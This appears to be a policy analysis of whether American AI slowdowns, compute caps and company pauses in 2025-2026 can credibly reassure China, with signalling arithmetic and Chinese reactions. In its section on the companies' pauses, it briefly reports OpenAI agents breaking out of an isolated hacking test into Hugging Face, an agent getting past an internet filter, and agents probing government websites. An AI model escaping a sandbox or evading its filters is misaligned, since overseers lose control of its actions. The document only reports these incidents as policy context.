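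The rule probably misses the effect of sudden changes in compute. Mint reports IFP's estimate that nearly a quarter of China's compute comes from chips that Chinese firms use remotely, which new American rules are making much harder to reach. Losing all of that would raise the American advantage from 16 times to about 21 times, which by the rule would add only a month and a half to China's lag. But Mint expects the effect over the next year to be painful, and Tencent's president has admitted that training will slow. A sudden loss of compute may hurt more than the long-run average suggests because companies have to rearrange their work. The same would be true of an American limit.

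IFP's estimate for distillation has less evidence behind it than its estimate for compute. ChinaTalk calls the evidence scarce and says it relies on experiments such as those DeepSeek published with its R1 model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes one such experiment, in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. That is a large gain, but a small model copying a bigger one from the same company is very different from a leading laboratory copying its strongest competitor. The same article puts the gap at three to six months and quotes the analyst Saif Khan's estimate that it could almost double without distillation. The gap would then be less than a year, compared with ChinaTalk's 13 or 14 months.

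*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. On this view, Chinese experts could write the starting material themselves, and their companies copy American models mainly because it is cheaper. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are "very jagged", meaning huge for some abilities, especially where a company has no training method of its own, and slight for others. ChinaTalk finds the most copying in software engineering, the skill a company needs to automate its own research.

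### Does the follower slow down too?

How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down depends mainly on how much of China's speed comes from American work. If American companies started seven months ahead and worked at half speed for a year, they would make six months' worth of progress. (All the figures except the seven-month lead are invented.) If Chinese companies carried on at full speed, the lead would shrink to one month. If they depended entirely on American work and slowed just as much, it would stay at seven. If they dropped to three-quarters speed, they would make nine months' progress and the lead would fall to four.

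The Hindustan Times article compares China to a water-skier, who may swing forward faster than the boat but cannot pass it, and might not overtake "even a slowing towboat". Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* partly supports this. It says a company with few chips can catch up by finding new methods faster than its richer competitors, repeating their work, or training on their models' output, but only the first offers a chance of overtaking. It adds, however, that a company that has caught up is better placed to leap ahead later, and a slower leader is easier to catch.

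Some Chinese companies are also giving up distillation, the training of their models on the outputs of American ones. In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff that the company would not use it, because it could help them catch up but would hardly help them get ahead. He accepted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. American companies have made copying harder, and Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around the measures. If the copying stops, the American lead should grow, but a later American slowdown would do less to slow China. The two halves of the optimistic case therefore conflict, because the reliance on American models that would make China slow down with America also keeps it closer behind.

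ChinaTalk separately considers a rule that makes companies hold back finished models for longer while testers examine them. If copying American models gains China about six months, and American companies delay each release by another six, Chinese companies lose about six months of new material to copy. The gap between the two countries' best models might hardly change, or might even shift in America's favour.

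The commercial loss would also differ from that of 1978. DuPont's European competitors kept the spray customers it gave up. According to ChinaTalk, American AI companies would lose revenue, but it would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

### The cheaper it is, the less it proves

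ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate AI without an agreement with China. If this is right, a slowdown is much easier to adopt than its opponents think, and is therefore poor evidence that a government would make sacrifices to reduce the danger. A government that was hardly concerned about the danger might still accept a limit that left it in the lead.

Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington would make a real sacrifice for safety. (All the figures here are invented.) Suppose also that 70% of governments willing to make such a sacrifice would adopt a slowdown that gave up little of their lead, and that 40% of unwilling governments would too. Only 20% of willing governments would adopt a slowdown that gave up most of their lead, compared with about 2% of unwilling ones.

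| | Chance that the United States adopts it | Official's estimate of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap slowdown | 49% | 43% |
| Costly slowdown | 7% | 81% |

A slowdown that risked America's lead in AI would be nearly conclusive evidence of sincerity, but it would almost never happen. Advocates of restraint cannot easily avoid this problem, because they have to persuade Congress in public, and they do so by arguing that China will not overtake a slower America. Chinese officials can read the same articles and will notice that the proposal comes with a promise to stay ahead.

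Drafting, in which followers advance by copying the leader, would also make the usual test of restraint unreliable. In the older cases, historians could ask whether the rival changed course after seeing the example. If American companies slowed and Chinese companies then slowed too, the Chinese companies might just have had less to copy. That would look like reciprocation even if nobody in Beijing had decided to slow down.

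One advantage of restraint that requires little sacrifice is that, like the switch to propane, it can show another government that a limit is practical. But a limit that is acceptable to the leader may not be acceptable to the follower. If the United States and China slow down equally, the United States stays ahead, and a Chinese official would see the proposal as an offer to make China's second place permanent.

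### Overwhelming power

Patell and Guest discuss two problems that make reassurance harder for AI than for aerosol sprays or even warheads. One is type shift, the chance that a government's intentions change, as France's did in 1995. With AI, the worry is that gaining power would itself cause the change. American leaders may sincerely want no conflict with China today but want something else once they are powerful enough to get whatever they want. Nobody has held such power before, so China has no record to judge by and may well assume the worst.

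Patell and Guest call the other problem power shift. The gains from overwhelming AI could be so large that any price paid beforehand would look small. Sums that are a serious loss today may be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer.

Invented figures show why this defeats an ordinary costly signal. Suppose being believed about the dangerous solvent is worth 10 to a sincere government and 2 to an insincere one. A ban that costs 5 separates them, because only the sincere government would accept that cost. Now suppose a peaceful America on the verge of overwhelming power would gain 60 from being believed, since rivals would not attack it first. An aggressive America would gain the same 60, plus a one-in-ten chance of a prize worth 1,000, for an expected total of 160. No cost can single out the peaceful government, because the aggressive one would accept any cost the peaceful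 one would, and a cost of 100 would deter only the peaceful one.

Patell and Guest study restraint in *using* powerful AI and leave aside the option of not building it, so the problems they identify apply differently to a limit on development. While a limit holds, Americans do not yet have overwhelming power, and a rival has to guess when they will lift the limit rather than how they would use that power. If the slowdown uses up only part of the American lead, as ChinaTalk expects of limits on compute, the United States will still build powerful AI first, but later. A Chinese official could be grateful for the extra time and still fear the outcome just as much.

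In Patell and Guest's hardest case, the rival is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power through AI. Real officials may doubt that AI can give anyone such power, that the Americans are about to get it, or that they would use it to destroy other states. Fairly modest reassurance might therefore be enough to stop a frightened government from attacking first. A rival that expects to catch up soon also needs reassurance only until then, and a seven-month lag makes that expectation reasonable. It would be less reasonable if AI systems came to do most of the work of building their successors, because a small lead might then grow instead of shrinking.

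Restraint can also frighten a rival. Patell and Guest warn that if Washington tightened its rules for weapons derived from AI, others might conclude that such weapons were on the way. American warnings about the dangers of CFCs did not make anyone want them more, but a government that limits AI because it is powerful also signals to its rivals that AI is worth having.

### Three sample rules

We can apply the three meanings of sincerity to three rules a government might adopt at home. "Doubtful rival" here means an official in Beijing who thinks Americans care mostly about winning.

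| Rule | Who bears the cost | Belief in the danger | Willingness to pay | No plan to exploit the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report safety tests | Companies, very little | Slight evidence | Almost none | None |
| Licence before release | Companies, in delayed sales | Good evidence | Some | None, and perhaps the reverse |
| Verified cap on training compute | Companies and the state, possibly most of the lead | Good evidence | Strong, if the cap is low | Some, while the cap and the inspections last |

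Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes American proposals that would require the largest AI companies to publish what their models may and may not do, write a safety policy, protect employees who report breaches of it, and test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons. Companies would have to tell the government if a model could do either. The essay calls these "relatively cheap asks", too small to affect the race with China. They are therefore also too small to convince China that the United States is sincere. A government indifferent to AI risk could pass the same law to calm its voters, and a hostile one would want to be the first to know which models can attack infrastructure.

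The reports could do more good than the duty. European officials in 1980 learned about ozone from American scientific papers and hardly mentioned the American ban. If companies published their test results instead of sending them only to officials in Washington, Chinese scientists could judge the danger for themselves without having to trust anyone's motives.

A licensing rule would require a company to get the government's permission before offering a new model to the public. The American government already has what ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* calls a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". A government that stops its own companies from selling their best product for months probably fears what the public might do with it. The rule is also modest evidence of willingness to pay, because the companies lose sales, although the Treasury loses little.

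A licence offers no reassurance because it restricts a model's release but not its training. During the delay, the company can use the new model to help build the next one, and the government, which must examine the model, sees it before anyone else. Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy. If ChinaTalk is right that this maintains or widens the gap, the doubtful official would be correct that the rule favours the United States. He might compare it with a country that stops selling a weapon abroad but keeps making it.

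Under a **verified cap on training compute**, the government would forbid any training run above a certain size and let foreigners check. Its value as a signal depends on the level. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, so a cap that cut them to a quarter of what they use now would still leave them with four times as much. It would restrain American companies but no Chinese ones, whereas in the CFC talks each side proposed a rule that restrained the other. By the rule of thumb from IFP's figures, it would also set the American companies back six and a half months, which is about their whole lead. An American government that only wanted to win would refuse such a cap unless it meant to cheat. A cap set above anything the companies were planning would restrain no one, so, like the European limit on CFC capacity, it would not show sincerity.

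The cap would have to cover every stage of training. American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, so a rule that counted only the initial training on text would miss most of that compute. The cap would also have to keep up with better methods, which get more out of the same number of chips.

Everything then depends on the word "verified". Suppose the doubtful official thinks there is a 50% chance that the Americans are secretly breaking the cap. If he has only satellites and newspapers, which would reveal a breach 10% of the time, a quiet year brings his suspicion down to 47%. If inspectors would find a breach 80% of the time, a clean report brings it down to 17%:

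(0.50 × 0.20) / (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 1) = 0.10 / 0.60 ≈ 17%

Inspectors that good do not exist yet. Patell and Guest describe the techniques for checking AI systems as young, and chips that could enforce limits on their own use might take several years to develop.

Even an honest cap would show only that the United States was not racing at present, since it could lift the cap and still have its chips. Patell and Guest suggest a remedy that would work for a cap as well as for a promise about use. The United States could keep a large share of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest admit that the idea is far outside normal policy and that it is hard to say how many chips would be enough. If the United States had overwhelming power, it might also try to take the chips back by force, though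 it would have to do so before the host noticed and switched them off.

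## How have rivals read the AI rules and pauses of 2025 and 2026?

In the older cases, a government limited itself or limited its own companies by law. Most of the AI restraint of 2026 came from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which stopped or delayed some of their own training while their government opposed any slowdown. Chinese officials had to judge the companies' announcements and then decide whether they could infer anything about the United States from them.

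### What the companies stopped

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were supposed to be taking a hacking test in isolation. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune on 18 August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and tightened security. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

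OpenAI paused again in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that month that an agent in training had got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its new safeguards.

Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

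In a more deliberate step, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and that no incident had caused the delay (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

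Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction in February. It dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Next Web describes this as weakening the pledge so that the company could keep pace with competitors. The old pledge had constrained Anthropic a little, because breaking it would have been embarrassing. A rival judging the delay in November could reasonably remember that Anthropic dropped the pledge when it became burdensome.

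| Act | Terms | Reason the company gave | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revises its pause pledge, February | No pause without a significant lead | Competitors had made no such promise | None, since it gained freedom |
| OpenAI's first pause, August | Two weeks without some training, with the largest run on hold for longer | The attack on Hugging Face | Weeks of progress on its newest models |
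| OpenAI's second pause, September | Until it trusts its new safeguards | Agents evading its controls | Unknown, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of a real competitive cost |
| Anthropic's delay, November to January | At least six weeks before pre-training | A higher standard of safety | Part of a lead of a few months |

### How much did the November delay cost?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, six weeks is about 12% to 23% of the lead over China. The real loss was probably smaller. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic made up some of the time by continuing its smaller research projects. Other American companies could also keep training, and one company's delay shortens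 the national lead only if that company is in front.

Some of what Anthropic gave up was harder to see. It moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. For 14 days after training each new model, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. If the employees stay in their new jobs, moving them may slow the company more than the 14-day delay does.

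*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that no outsider saw the original November date and none will see training begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough. The products it earns money from arrived on schedule, and it released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading on Nasdaq. The shares rose about 7% on the day it announced the delay. The announcement may have had little to do with the rise, because an index was adding the company that day and some funds had to buy, but investors did not treat the delay as a loss.

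The same post reports that the prospectus Anthropic filed for investors on 26 October had already mentioned a postponement of "more than a month". The blogger takes this as proof that the company was presenting old news as leadership. For a foreign observer, the prospectus is the best public evidence that the delay happened, because Anthropic could face legal penalties for misleading investors and had no reason to write its list of risks with Beijing in mind. In Jervis's terms, the filing is therefore closer to an index than the essay is.

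Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic would accept a real setback for the sake of safety. (The figures are invented.) If 60% of companies like that would announce a six-week delay, and 40% of other companies would too because it pleases customers and nobody can check, his estimate should rise to about 39%. If an auditor he trusted had confirmed the delay, so that only 10% of the other companies could make the same claim, it should rise to 72%:

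(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with an employee's access, which might help. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this an excellent commitment that has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because the companies are protecting their trade secrets. Chinese officials would also have to trust evaluators an American company had chosen.

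### Was any of this American policy?

Firms imposed all of these pauses themselves, and each could end its own without asking anyone. The White House contributed the Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that month that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

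Congress had done little by the end of the year. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Republicans followed Trump in dismissing calls for regulation and that legislation had largely stalled. At the Asia-Pacific economic summit (APEC) in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. Although two companies have promised caution, a foreign government has good reason to judge what the American state will do by the president's statements.

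The US government did impose a binding limit in June, but it applied to foreigners. Citing national security, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone who was not an American national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from all customers. A Chinese official would have learned that Washington considered the models dangerous in foreign hands, which is some evidence that it believed in the danger but no evidence of goodwill.

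*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law that would come closer to the older cases. It would require risk assessments, independent tests and evaluators inside the companies, limit how fast AI systems can build their own successors, and slow the development of the most capable models. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more powerful new model to improve the next one. That would answer one objection to licensing the release of models, which is that a company could still use an unreleased model in research. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass something like it, though the White House is likely to resist.

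OpenAI's reply the same day was vaguer about government. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people and raising the limit as safety methods improve. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that laboratories calculate this differently, so a rival could not easily compare one company's figure with another's.

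### The Foreign Ministry answers an essay

Beijing's first public reply came before the November delay and answered Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He also urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China and to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. He warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, as quoted in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

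Two days later a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticized "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development of AI. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presents his statement as a reply to the proposal to hold China back. The ministry was unlikely to welcome that proposal whatever it thought of the slowdown, so its reply does not show whether Chinese diplomats would have dismissed a slowdown without the chip controls.

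Amodei has combined caution with competition each time. In his November essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, and he backs three bills on technology controls against China. He also praises the new AI-incident hotline with Beijing. His position is consistent, since someone who fears both reckless development and a Chinese lead would want to slow down at home and hold China back. But to a Chinese reader, the chip controls make the slowdown look like part of a plan to stay ahead. Kennedy's 1963 pledge came with talks in Moscow and no demand that Khrushchev accept new sanctions.

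### "They all want others to slow down"

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, reports expert opinion. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, of an institute for trade research, said Americans expect others to treat them as they would treat others.

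The newspaper also quoted Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who said a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge. It concluded that he and Amodei both wanted to contain China. No American decision about the pace of AI can change the mind of a reader who treats calling for a slowdown and refusing one as equally good evidence of a wish to contain China. American officials came close to this position in 1985, when they saw a longer Soviet halt as more propaganda.

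Ma's argument about motive is still reasonable. Global Times, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, says the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed to 2.7%. A company that expects to lose its lead gives up little by asking everybody to slow down. If the gap is closer to Epoch AI's average of seven months, Amodei was risking more.

Ma's prediction was less accurate. OpenAI had already paused once when he made it, and it paused again within two weeks. Anthropic has told its investors, at some legal risk, that it delayed a training run. Ma could answer that the stoppages were short and sales continued, but some companies did slow part of their work without waiting for China to do the same.

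### Scholars in Shanghai and Hong Kong

Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai had made a more careful case in June, after Anthropic called for leading laboratories in several countries to be ready to slow down or pause together. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) sets out three grounds for doubt:

- **Verification.** A company can say it has slowed down and carry on inside a private data centre. Anthropic's own report admitted that this would be harder to check than nuclear weapons.
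- **Money.** Anthropic had filed confidential papers for a sale of shares three days before it issued the call, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. A reputation for safety raises its value, and figures meant to alarm the public also advertise how good its models are.
- **National security.** The US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company had reportedly sent it six engineers to help design offensive cyber operations.

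The scholars drew heavily on American critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who accused Anthropic of using fear to bring in rules that would suppress cheaper competitors, and Altman, who had called its approach "fear-based marketing". DuPont's public opposition to the CFC spray ban helped to show that the ban hurt. By contrast, Anthropic's opponents in Washington say that the company would gain from regulation, which gives Chinese readers a reason to think its motive is selfish.

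The same article describes Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which seems at first to be evidence of the company's sincerity. Early in 2026 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defense secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said this could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

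By Bowen's standard, Anthropic's defiance of a powerful government department, at such a loss to itself, should persuade. The Fudan scholars treat the quarrel as part of the company's public image. This could be the motivated scepticism that Kertzer and colleagues describe, but the scholars also make the substantive objection that the ban on mass surveillance protects only people in the United States. A companion piece that one of them co-wrote, Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), adds that Amodei's proposed law would ban fully autonomous weapons only in domestic use. A Chinese reader could believe that Anthropic made a large sacrifice for its principles and still find nothing in them that protects China.

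The companion piece does accept that mandatory testing would help with technical risks, and says that safety claims and commercial interests can reinforce each other. On this reading, Anthropic may be sincere about the danger and also profit from warning about it, much as DuPont could support a treaty on CFCs while expecting to sell the substitutes.

Senior Chinese specialists took a similar position at a forum in Hong Kong after the November announcements, according to a South China Morning Post account relayed in Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee for AI, said that "development is paramount", but he would restrict systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy,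 thought evidence and markets should set the pace rather than "powerful figures with vested interests", as the newspaper paraphrased him. He also wanted to require companies to report incidents. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that a company may not know beforehand when a model will cross the limits set for it.

The panellists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with AI that helps to build its own successors, which is the danger Amodei most wants to slow. Chinese experts therefore share a good deal of the concern, which they could have learned from the technical literature and their own laboratories. But they doubt that American companies are free of self-interest, and they see no reason for China to copy the remedy. European officials in 1980 had likewise read the American science and declined to follow the American example.

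### How Washington reads China's rules

China has its own binding AI rules, several of which predate any American company's pause. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) says China has been more aggressive than the United States in adopting AI laws. Companies must register certain algorithms, and the Cyberspace Administration supervises assessments of chatbots before it licenses them. Other rules cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings) and generative AI. Beijing has no comprehensive AI law yet, but it confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one.

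These rules seem to have earned China little credit in Washington. The Trump administration called its 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. In September 2026 Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed China only as a competitor the United States had to stay ahead of, and Amodei told CBS that his hardest problem was what to do if China did not slow down too. None of them mentioned that China already regulates AI more tightly than the United States.

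China's chatbot rules are weak evidence that Beijing worries about dangerous AI. They mostly govern what companies may offer the public, and a government that wanted to control information would adopt them even if it thought advanced AI was safe. Werbach notes that China uses algorithms and facial recognition widely in governing its people, including against the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang. An American official who knows this can explain the rules without supposing that Beijing fears losing control of AI.

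The rules also don't restrict the military. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think-tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its enemies. Chinese scholars make the same complaint about American restraint, pointing to the National Security Agency.

China's rules legally bind its companies but do not slow the training of better models. The American pauses did slow training, but no law required them. Each government can therefore criticize the other's restraint for lacking what it cares about most. The CFC talks of the early 1980s stalled over a similar pair of complaints.

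Werbach thinks the two countries may be closer than they look. Both have a stake in preventing AI systems from acting in ways their makers did not intend, and they could work on common testing methods. He doubts that either would give up using AI for cyberattacks or spying, which are among the uses the other side fears most.

### A hotline and an unwritten promise

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. Their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue, which the United States calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported in September 2026 that the next exchange was due by November.

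The two leaders met again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the summit, and by December the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Gong said the two sides still had to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents to report.

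The published accounts of these agreements do not attribute them to any pause or rule on either side. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says that concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the September agenda. The dates also make it unlikely that the pauses helped. OpenAI's first pause and Anthropic's summer suspension came before the September summit, but OpenAI's second pause came at about the same time as the dialogue was announced, and Amodei published the November delay after both meetings.

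The summer's incidents probably explain both the pauses and the hotline. After agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI had reason to stop training them, and two governments had reason to want a direct line. Because the pauses came first, an observer could mistake them for the cause of the hotline. The leaders also had older common ground, since Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in late 2024, well before any company's pause, that only a human should be able to launch a nuclear strike.

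The warnings may have contributed more than the restraint. Amodei's September essay appeared less than two weeks before the summit and drew a reply from the Foreign Ministry, which kept the subject in the news. But AI governance was already expected to be on the agenda, and both governments could want to hear about future accidents without believing that Anthropic was sincere.

### Echoes of 1985, without the archives

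The Chinese reception resembles Washington's response to Gorbachev. Both audiences first suspected a bid for publicity, which Washington linked to the Hiroshima anniversary and Chinese readers to a share sale. Both also pointed to what the other side did around the time of its announcement. Reagan said the Soviets had "finished their tests", and the Fudan scholars observed that Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after calling for the world to be able to pause. In each case the complaint was fair about the announcement but less fair about later conduct. Anthropic, for example, went on to delay a training run in the autumn.

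The differences from Gorbachev's nuclear test moratorium matter more for anyone hoping to do better. Gorbachev asked Reagan to join him and offered inspections. Neither American company made China an offer, and the essay that Beijing answered included a call for Washington to keep chips from Chinese firms. Gorbachev also led a state that could halt all its nuclear tests. If Anthropic stops, OpenAI, Google and the Pentagon can continue, so even a Chinese official who fully trusted Amodei would have learned little about what the United States will do.

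China has not visibly reciprocated. It was already working on a general AI law in May, before the summer's pauses, so if the law passes next year, it will be poor evidence that the American example worked. It would be much better evidence if a Chinese developer announced its own delay and gave the American one as a reason, but none has done so.

All the Chinese opinion here is public. The Foreign Ministry was speaking to foreign journalists, Global Times was publishing in English, and the Hong Kong panellists had an international audience. The June article from Fudan is slightly better evidence because it first appeared in Chinese, on the messaging service WeChat, for domestic readers. But its authors also write under a government with a position on the subject. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks comes closest to a view of the private discussions, but he gave it on television.

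No Chinese records from 2026 are available that compare with the American cables and diaries of 1985. Xi's advisers may think the American companies are frightened and be quietly glad of it, or they may have decided that the pauses are too small to discuss. Little more is known about what American officials privately think of China's AI rules.
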